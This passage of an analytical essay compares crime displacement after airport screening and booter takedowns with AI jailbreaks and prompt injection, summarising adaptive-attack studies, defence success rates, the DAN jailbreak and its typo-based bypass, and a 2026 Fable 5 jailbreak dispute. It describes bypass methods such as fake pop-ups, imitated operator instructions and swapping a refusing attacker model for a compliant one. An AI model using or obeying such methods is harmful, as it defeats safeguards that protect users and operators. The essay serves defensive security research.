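The United States began compulsory screening of airline passengers in 1973. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, estimated that without screening, and with the risk of arrest unchanged from 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings by the end of 1976 than the 11 that occurred. Landes judged the programme highly effective at preventing hijackings but enormously expensive.

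*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Its statistical model allowed the count for one kind to depend on earlier counts of the others, and estimated how each count changed when a new policy began. The model could therefore show whether one kind of attack rose as another fell, whereas a count of hijackings alone can't show what would-be hijackers did instead.

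After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges became more common. Attacks on diplomats fell too, so attackers did not switch to every alternative. When governments fortified their embassies, sieges fell in the long run and assassinations rose. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complicated operations, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

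Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, they found that security reduced hijackings by about six per period, while other attacks rose by about seven. The combined effect was not statistically significant. However, four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one episode than to five separate tests. Counting incidents also gives the kidnapping of one person the same weight as the hijacking of a full airliner. A Public Safety Canada summary of counterterrorism research found almost no high-quality evaluations.

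Later work found less substitution. *Unstoppable?* (Hsu, 2011) used the Global Terrorism Database to test three counterterrorism measures and found that they mostly worked without pushing terrorists towards other weapons, targets or types of attack. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) examined the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and did not find the shift that sceptics expected, from targets in the United States to American targets abroad.

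*A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) is perhaps the most relevant of these studies because it covers only groups that had attacked aviation before the metal detectors were introduced, and so had lost a method they used. Hsu and Apel found a mixture of displacement and diffusion across types of attack, targets and weapons.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that terrorists always find another way. But their switch to other methods after the metal detectors is much better documented than anything comparable among burglars, and the rational choice account may explain why. An organised group with members, weapons and money can already use several methods. If it wants hostages to bargain with, a kidnapping may serve almost as well as a hijacking.

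### Takedowns of online services

Distance and territory restrict online offenders much less than offline ones. A criminal website that loses its address can have a new one within hours. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) proposes a new definition of place for the internet, based on a site's function and state as well as its location.

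The best evidence comes from DDoS-for-hire services, known as booters. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the attacker floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters sell these attacks from a few dollars a month. Their customers need almost no technical skill and include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or knock an opponent out of a game.

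In December 2022, American, British and Dutch police began the largest operation against booters until then. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, who studied the operation in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), had helped the police monitor and rank the services beforehand. They also hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, which let them see who was still trying to visit. To measure attacks, they combined industry data, counts that the booters published and records from decoy machines.

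| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that police seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to a working site | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

The 20–40% figure is probably an upper estimate, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues allowed for seasonal patterns and earlier trends in their model, but could not fully separate the effect of the takedown from that of the holiday.

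Nearly half the operators gave up after the first seizures, which is unexpected on the hydraulic view. One wrote that the income was "risky and unsustainable". Others tried to sell their source code or looked for freelance programming work. But all 11 booters that police seized in May returned, nine of them for the second time. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only operators who were weakly committed. If so, the second operation had less effect partly because the people most likely to quit had already left, much as higher costs in the model of switching methods left the most determined attackers.

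Visits to the reopened sites were 80–90% lower than visits to the old ones, so most customers did not move with the operators. Attacks recovered anyway. Two large booters that accounted for over half of self-reported attacks survived both operations, and smaller ones entered the market. Some customers may also have found other ways to attack. A quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried more than one site, which suggests that many customers already knew of an alternative.

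Payment was a bigger obstacle for customers. After PayPal closed booters' accounts, operators began to accept Bitcoin. But Brunt and colleagues found in the records of vDOS, a large booter, that only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, although it was available to all of them. Spam sellers had depended on card payments for much the same reason.

Warnings worked for a while too. From December 2017 to June 2018 Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, and the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. During the later takedowns the agency also ran fake booters that collected registrations and then displayed a warning. Vu and colleagues found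 that people on a popular hacking forum no longer thought booters were legal, although many had five years earlier.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) says it would be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and served only committed criminals. That would be progress, though the market still exists. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that took part, reports that in 2026 American authorities and their partners disrupted two networks of hijacked devices, Aisuru and Kimwolf, and shut down the booters that used them. The networks had hijacked an estimated one to four million devices.

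Malware operators are typically more skilled than booter customers. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) followed three malware operations for a year after authorities moved against them in late 2015, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software.

Dridex, a program that steals banking details, spread more widely while the authorities were redirecting its traffic, and its operators may have been preparing for the disruption or retaliating. Its activity declined only some months later. Network activity from Dorkbot, which steals data and installs other malware, dropped sharply but soon recovered, possibly because its operators had spare servers. Activity from Upatre, which installs other malware, fell sharply after police raided an allied group in Moscow. By the following spring, Upatre's operators had largely moved from email services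 and .com addresses to a file-hosting site and automatically generated Russian addresses.

Three cases are too few to establish how malware operators usually respond, and they change servers constantly even when nobody is chasing them. But the pattern agrees with a broader study by Edwards and colleagues, which Ife and colleagues summarise. It found that most takedowns of spam networks had little effect after six weeks, but that operations in which the authorities seized equipment tended to have more lasting effects.

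### What carries over to AI misuse

The 26% figure for displacement does not carry over to AI. It comes mainly from offenders who would have had to find another street, building or time, whereas a jailbreak is a change of method, the kind of displacement that evaluators measured least well. Rewording a request takes seconds, and the user doesn't have to travel, learn a new neighbourhood or deal with rivals. A user who is refused also knows at once that the attempt failed, and usually faces no further consequence.

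The difference between casual and committed offenders does seem to carry over to AI. Someone who asks a model for something harmful out of anger or curiosity may well give up after a refusal, as many of Bennett and Wright's burglars said they would. The state-backed hackers who kept giving Gemini new excuses behaved more like the operators who bought another domain. They had a job to do and knew several ways to do it. The first premise therefore holds for some attackers but not others, and a company needs to know which kind it is dealing with.

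An AI company could measure displacement better than most police forces can, because its logs record what users ask after a refusal. It could calculate the share of users who reword the request and try again. That figure would correspond to Bennett and Wright's 43%, but it would be based on what people did rather than what they said they would do. The logs would not show which users had moved to another company's model, just as a crime study that covers only one street misses crime that moves to the next.

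Diffusion of benefits may be harder to achieve with refusals alone. Thieves who don't know where patrols go avoid even the streets without them, but a user can find out what a model will refuse by asking, at almost no risk. Account bans and warnings, by contrast, arrive later and leave users unsure what gave them away. The booter research suggests that this uncertainty can change behaviour, at least among people who had not thought of themselves as criminals.

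Dividing offenders into casual and committed also has a weakness, because a teenager who can't carry out a DDoS attack can rent one from a booter service. Likewise, if skilled attackers share or sell working jailbreaks, casual users no longer need persistence or skill of their own, and a safeguard that would have stopped them may no longer work. Removing the supplier then matters more than discouraging each customer, although the takedowns suggest that other suppliers may appear within weeks.

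Some people will persist, and how much that matters depends on the harm. If a safeguard stops most casual users from generating abusive images of their classmates, it has prevented a great deal of harm even if the rest get through. The same success rate would offer little protection against biological weapons, because one committed group could be enough to carry out an attack.

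## Experiments with attackers who adapt to AI defences

Criminologists rarely managed to observe offenders changing their methods. AI researchers can observe such changes more easily in a laboratory, because they play the attacker themselves and can count every attempt. Their experiments test the second premise, that attackers can replace a blocked method with little effort.

The results depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. In a fixed test, researchers run a list of attacks written without the defence in mind and count how many still work. In an adaptive test, the attacker may study the defence, or change the attack after each failure and try again. Both tests produce an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. A low rate in a fixed test means only that the defence stops most of the attacks on the list.

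### The precedent of adversarial images

Researchers had already learned that defences can fail when attackers adapt to them from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image-recognition model get them wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detection methods they examined. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine new defences mainly hid the signal attackers use to work out how to change each pixel. They bypassed six of the seven completely and the other partly. Almost nobody ran adaptive tests in 2017, but by 2020 nearly every new defence came with one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all thirteen defences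 they tried, often because the original testers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. The main defence that survived adaptive testing was adversarial training, in which developers keep generating new attacks against the model while they train it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but scales poorly to large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary images.

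### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) argued that developers of language-model defences had forgotten this lesson. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

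| Family | How it works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording that stresses the user's real task or discourages harmful answers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate classifier to flag attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the rest |
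| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 76–95% for MELON |

The figures don't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each developer's own test procedure where they could.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Each worked by proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The first used the model's internal workings to calculate which words to change. This method suits images better than text, and the researchers used it against only one defence. The second was a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it as its attacks came closer to succeeding. The third used a language model to rewrite the most promising attempts over many generations, with a limit of 800 tries. The fourth was more than 500 people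 in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The largest gap between fixed and adaptive attacks appeared on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks that include prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while their own automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

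That 1% is a little misleading because it comes from Spotlighting on a single model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28% of the fixed attacks succeeded with Spotlighting, compared with 30% without a defence. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted all the fixed attacks even without a defence. The search broke it in 75% of cases without Spotlighting and in 47% with it. Spotlighting therefore helped GPT-5 Mini, but this could not have shown up in a fixed test because the model already resisted every attack.

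The study's closest measure of the effort needed to evade a defence is the number of tries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the search needed a median of 13 tries to find an attack that worked. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching each raised the median to only 14, while MELON raised it to 20 and PIGuard to 46. These figures leave out the cases where the search failed, so they understate PIGuard's effect.

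As a group, people did better than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, somebody in the competition always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 managed 75%, and the other two who attempted them all did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. Against MELON on one version of Gemini, for example, only 0.4% worked. The group's perfect score therefore shows that somebody in a large crowd could break these defences, but not that a typical person could. One person's success still matters if they share the method.

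### Why training on known attacks did not generalise

Training a model on examples of attacks may not prepare it for new ones. MetaSecAlign was trained this way, and its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search by Nasr and colleagues reached a success rate of 96%.

Machine learning usually works because the cases a model handles in use resemble those it trained on, but an attacker deliberately looks for cases that don't. Collections of known attacks are also small, so a model can learn what those attacks look like without learning what makes them attacks. In most of the successful attempts against this family of defences, the attacking model imitated instructions from the system's operator. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that training is brittle when the examples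 cover too few strategies.

Adversarial training worked better with images because developers kept generating new attacks against the latest version of the model during training. Even then, it protected mainly against the kind of attack they had generated. This approach is also hard to repeat with language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that image researchers usually allowed the attacker only tiny changes to the pixels, a range that a computer could search well. Someone attacking a language model can write anything. Text also can't be changed by tiny degrees as a pixel can, so a search gets less guidance on what to try next. People still find attacks that automated searches miss, so developers can't yet generate the full range of attacks to train on.

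### Cheaper attackers and newer tests

Researchers have since repeated the exercise with weaker attackers. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker six rounds and did not tell it which defence it faced or what the user had asked the agent to do. A language model rewrote the planted text after each round, with only the last version's success rate as feedback. On GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, the PIGuard defence stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the adaptive ones succeeded.

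The filters did worst when the user's request was vague. Attacks got past PIGuard 17% of the time when the user had spelled out what to do, and 54% of the time when the user had told the agent to carry out whatever was on a to-do list. An attacker who can add an item to the list doesn't need to write anything that looks like a command, so a filter has little to detect.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested jailbreaks on two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama. Giving the attacker ten attempts raised the success rate by 8 to 40 percentage points. On Qwen, most of the increase came from trying again rather than from learning from the model's replies. In a sample of 100 harmful requests to the undefended model, an attacker that saw the replies succeeded on 72, compared with 70 for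 one that knew only that its earlier attempts had failed.

The fixed test was also a poor basis for choosing a defence. On Llama, Spotlighting and a simple reminder to behave safely looked about equally good, with attack success rates of 7% and 8%. But after ten attempts, attackers had beaten Spotlighting on 31% of requests and the reminder on 16%.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) studied web agents, which click and type on websites for a user. Its test pages showed ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a security check or a notice that the user's session had expired. The pop-up's button either opened a page the attacker controlled or downloaded a file, but nothing in a screenshot revealed this. The attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the file, granted a permission or typed into a fake login form. The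 attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to adjust the pop-up.

Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both for agents that saw only screenshots and for agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. But most of the defences had already failed against the first, fixed version of the new pages, so the attacker had little to gain by adapting. The exception was SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots. For agents that received the list, the attack success rate against SnapGuard rose from 16% to 81% once the attacker could adapt. Several of the defences that failed against the fixed pages had stopped almost all attacks that used older, more explicit pop-ups.

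Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. It then stopped all of the fixed attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

The studies differ on how often an attack that succeeds against one model also works on others, which would save the attacker effort. The pages that Zhang and colleagues had refined against one model also worked on two others behind the same defences, between 84% and 95% of the time on average. Bayoumi and colleagues took the jailbreaks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed each one once against Llama, where only 7% worked. The results may differ because a plausible pop-up may fool many agents for the same reason it fools people, while a jailbreak may depend on the quirks of one model.

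The attacker's own AI model can be an obstacle too. *MetaPI* (2026) reports that a GPT model used as an attacker succeeded only 29% of the time because it refused to write prompt injections. An attacker can get round this by using a more compliant model.

Adaptive testing is still not routine. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a new way to train agents to resist injections, claims protection only against fixed attacks. Its developers tried an adaptive attack, but the search never got feedback it could use to improve the attack, so they sensibly did not count the result as evidence that the defence was robust.

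### Which defences held up better

Each row of the table compares the results of fixed and adaptive attacks on one of six defences against prompt injection. The rows aren't comparable with one another because the researchers used different models and attackers. The figures for PromptArmor and Sanitizer come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), and those for Progent come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

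| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Looks for signs of an injection in screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PromptArmor | Finds suspicious text and cuts it out | 8.0% | 75.5% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| Sanitizer | Rewrites what the agent reads, leaving out injections | 0% | 30.0% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
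| PIGuard | Flags text that looks like an injection | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions, with help from a model that judges instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent | Limits the agent's actions by explicit rules | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

Defences that limit what an agent may do held up best because they depend less on how an attack is worded. A filter has to recognise the attack, so rewording can defeat it. Progent instead checks whether the rules for the user's task allow the action, however the attacker phrased the request. CaMeL and ROPE, two similar defences that Ma and colleagues tested, track where information came from, which rewording doesn't change. DRIFT was somewhat easier to beat, probably because part of it is a language model that attackers can fool.

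These limits make agents less useful. CaMeL was the most effective defence in that study, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Progent and ROPE reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Filters also make agents less useful, as PIGuard cut the agents' success on ordinary tasks by between a quarter and a half.

*The Attacker Moves Second* didn't test defences like CaMeL because, in most of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the agent settled its plan before reading the attacker's text, so the attack was bound to fail. The paper's results are therefore evidence mainly against defences that try to recognise attacks or persuade the model to ignore them.

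No one has shown that limits on actions would withstand an equally determined attacker either. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops security tools of this kind, tested Progent on one weak model with one handwritten adaptive attack. The attack did slightly worse than the fixed one, perhaps because its disguise made the agent less likely to obey it. The researchers warn that confidence in defences that limit actions rests mostly on tests with fixed attacks, as confidence in filters once did.

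Checking an action against the user's task, as DeAction does, also helped in the web study. Among agents given a list of page elements, DeAction allowed the fewest successful attacks of any defence, but the attack success rate was still 74%. It worked best against requests for permissions, since allowing notifications has nothing to do with a task such as finding a cheap television. But it also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. For agents that saw only screenshots, the best defence was a set of worked examples of safe behaviour, with an attack success rate of 70%. The examples included refusing to enter a password, and this defence worked best against fake login forms.

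Bayoumi and colleagues had the most success against jailbreaks with a simple harm-based safeguard in which the model checks its own answer outside the conversation, away from the attacker's arguments. Combining this check with warnings in the prompt reduced the attack success rate after ten attempts from 74% to 45% on Qwen and from 48% to 12% on Llama. On Llama, however, the combination was not significantly better than the safety reminder alone.

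### What the experiments can show about real attackers

Attackers in laboratory experiments pursue a fixed goal without giving up, often have plenty of computing power, and are not banned after repeated failures. The experiments therefore show that attackers can switch methods, but not how often real attackers do so. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was to break them.

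The point about computing power is much weaker now. The attacker in *AutoDojo* had six rounds, and Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per harmful request on a single consumer graphics card. Setting up such a search still takes some skill, but an ordinary criminal could afford to run one.

The lack of bans matters more, at least for jailbreaks, because in the tests by Bayoumi and colleagues the attacker's first attempt did about as well as a fixed attack, and the gains came from later attempts. A company that suspended accounts after one blocked request would prevent many of those attempts. It would also suspend innocent people, since the strongest defence on Qwen refused 20% of a set of harmless requests worded to sound dangerous. Banned users may also be able to open new accounts.

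Bans are less effective against prompt injection, because someone who plants text on a website needs no account with the AI company. Such an attacker can also practise on another model, as the results with pop-ups suggest. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, working as a coding agent. Adaptive injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. Some cases must therefore be much harder to break than others, even with repeated attempts.

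Because the attacker's goal is fixed, the tests can both overstate and understate the threat from real attackers. Real attackers may give up or settle for something easier, but a thief can also choose the least protected victim, while a laboratory attacker usually has to make an agent perform one particular action. Some successful attacks may also be of little use to an attacker. Rando and colleagues point out that tests of jailbreaks often rely on another AI model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and that even people struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work if they lack expert knowledge.

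Security researchers reply more generally that a defence must be judged by the strongest plausible attacker. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how their system works. Athalye and colleagues also note that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A company can't choose who attacks it, and if its defence has survived only because nobody capable has tried to break it, the company won't find out until somebody does.

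This is a good reason not to rely on a defence that has passed only fixed tests, but such a defence can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks, and Rando and colleagues distinguish reducing the average number of failures from preventing the worst ones. The range of plausible attackers also depends on what the system protects. An agent that can move a company's money will attract people willing to spend a few days searching for an attack that works, but one that recommends recipes probably won't.

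The experiments show fairly clearly that when a defence recognises known attacks, an attacker with some automation can often replace a blocked method within a few dozen tries. It is less clear how well strict limits on an agent's actions hold up, because they have faced fewer and weaker adaptive attacks. Only records of actual misuse can show how many real attackers would make those few dozen tries.

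## The patching cycle

A company can usually block a working jailbreak once it learns of it. Somebody then finds another, and the company blocks that one too. How long each side takes is the best evidence of how easily attackers can replace a method when a real company is trying to stop them.

The cycle begins when the company's own testers or an outside researcher finds a jailbreak, or when attackers use one and leave traces in the logs. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly to look for such traces. An outsider who finds a jailbreak has to report it to someone who can act on it. Engineers then reproduce it to check that it works and see what else it unlocks. They add examples of it to the training data for the model or a classifier, check that the change doesn't block too many harmless requests, and release the update. Attackers notice that their prompt has stopped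 working and try variants until one gets through.

### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known early jailbreak told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them by how similar their wording was. The earliest prompt in the DAN group appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums about a month later.

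The group stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it. By then people had other prompts, including a family that claimed to switch on a "developer mode" and was on average more than twice as long. Amateurs did most of this work. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts continued for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts in public, to avoid detection.

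Shen and colleagues also tested the main groups of prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, using questions that OpenAI's policy did not allow it to answer.

| Version | Answered when asked directly | Answered with an average jailbreak | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

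The model answered so many direct questions because the list included requests for legal and financial advice as well as malware. The June update barely affected the jailbreaks, but the November one stopped most of them. After that, someone who used an old jailbreak was less likely to get an answer than someone who simply asked. The new version even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with one of the old prompts. OpenAI had apparently taught the system to recognise the prompts whatever the question, which makes this an almost purely technique-based safeguard.

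The patch was also easy to get around. Random typos in 5% of a prompt's words raised the average success rate from 10% to 39%, and typos in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's rate from 48% to 86%. Fewer than ten rewordings were typically enough to improve on the original. The patch still had some value, because the average reworded prompt did much worse than the originals had in June, but that value is small if attackers share only the best prompt.

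### Blocking an attack's relatives

A patch is more useful if it also stops variants that nobody has tried yet. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defender could block such variants after seeing one successful attack of a given kind. It covered six known kinds of jailbreak, such as putting a request into cipher or leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. For each kind, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the attack the defender had seen, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations, along with harmless requests, to train a classifier that checks what users type.

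The trained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, averaged over three models. It cut the success rate of altered versions it had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, by 93.6%. When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of all attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they added the full set of imitations.

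Another defence in the study searched for telltale patterns of text. It did nearly as well against attacks of the same kind but much worse against the altered ones. Bianco's pyramid would suggest this result, because attackers can easily change a string of characters.

The best classifier hardly increased refusals of ordinary requests. However, its harmless training examples came from the same collection of chats as the test, so refusals could rise more on other chats. A more serious limitation is that Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance. Fixed tests of this kind made the defences examined by Nasr and colleagues look stronger than they were. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the company responded might design attacks to get around that response. They also assume that the company notices successful jailbreaks soon after they happen.

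Since then, finding a replacement has become harder on some systems, while attackers' tools have improved. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a short history. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak for one defence in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they did find narrower ones. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published an automated method that refines an attack using only the system's replies. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

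Fable 5 was not fully resistant either. According to Anthropic documentation cited by CNAS, the institute jailbroke it for a single exchange within hours and extended the attack to longer tasks within days. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak.

The difficulty varies a good deal between companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Blocking one jailbreak in such models leaves an attacker many others.

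### Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company's own teams, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

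On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials with a report on how its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

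Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the licence requirement covered giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply selectively, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

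Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not give a block rate for variants of the technique, which would be a better indication of how long the fix is likely to last, or say how many extra false positives the classifier causes. It said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

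The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 20 days after Amazon's call. Some of those days were spent on negotiation, so 20 days is an upper limit on how long the repair took.

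### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In his account, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

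Other officials complained mainly about the company's attitude. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. The government may also have had a reason for the order that had little to do with Amazon's report. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to a suspicion that a Chinese group had obtained Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

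Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

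In a later account on 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model the company tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5, so Fable 5 still provided no added capability. But its safeguards are supposed to prevent it from writing exploits, so they had failed at a task that mattered, even if this particular failure was harmless.

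Anthropic has the stronger argument about what the bypass produced. It named the models it compared, and others can repeat the test. The officials quoted by Axios and Fox Business described no output that only a Mythos-class model could have written. The government seems to have worried more about what someone might get through the same gap next. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos, which helps explain why Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models failed to sway it (Fortune, 2026).

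The NSA's assessment might have shown whether that worry was justified, but only a one-sentence summary of it reached the press. Anthropic objected that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, hardly any company could release a new model. That seems right, since narrow jailbreaks can get past every company's safeguards.

### Scoring a jailbreak by what it unlocks

The dispute left both sides wanting an agreed measure of severity. On its return to the market, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

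- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
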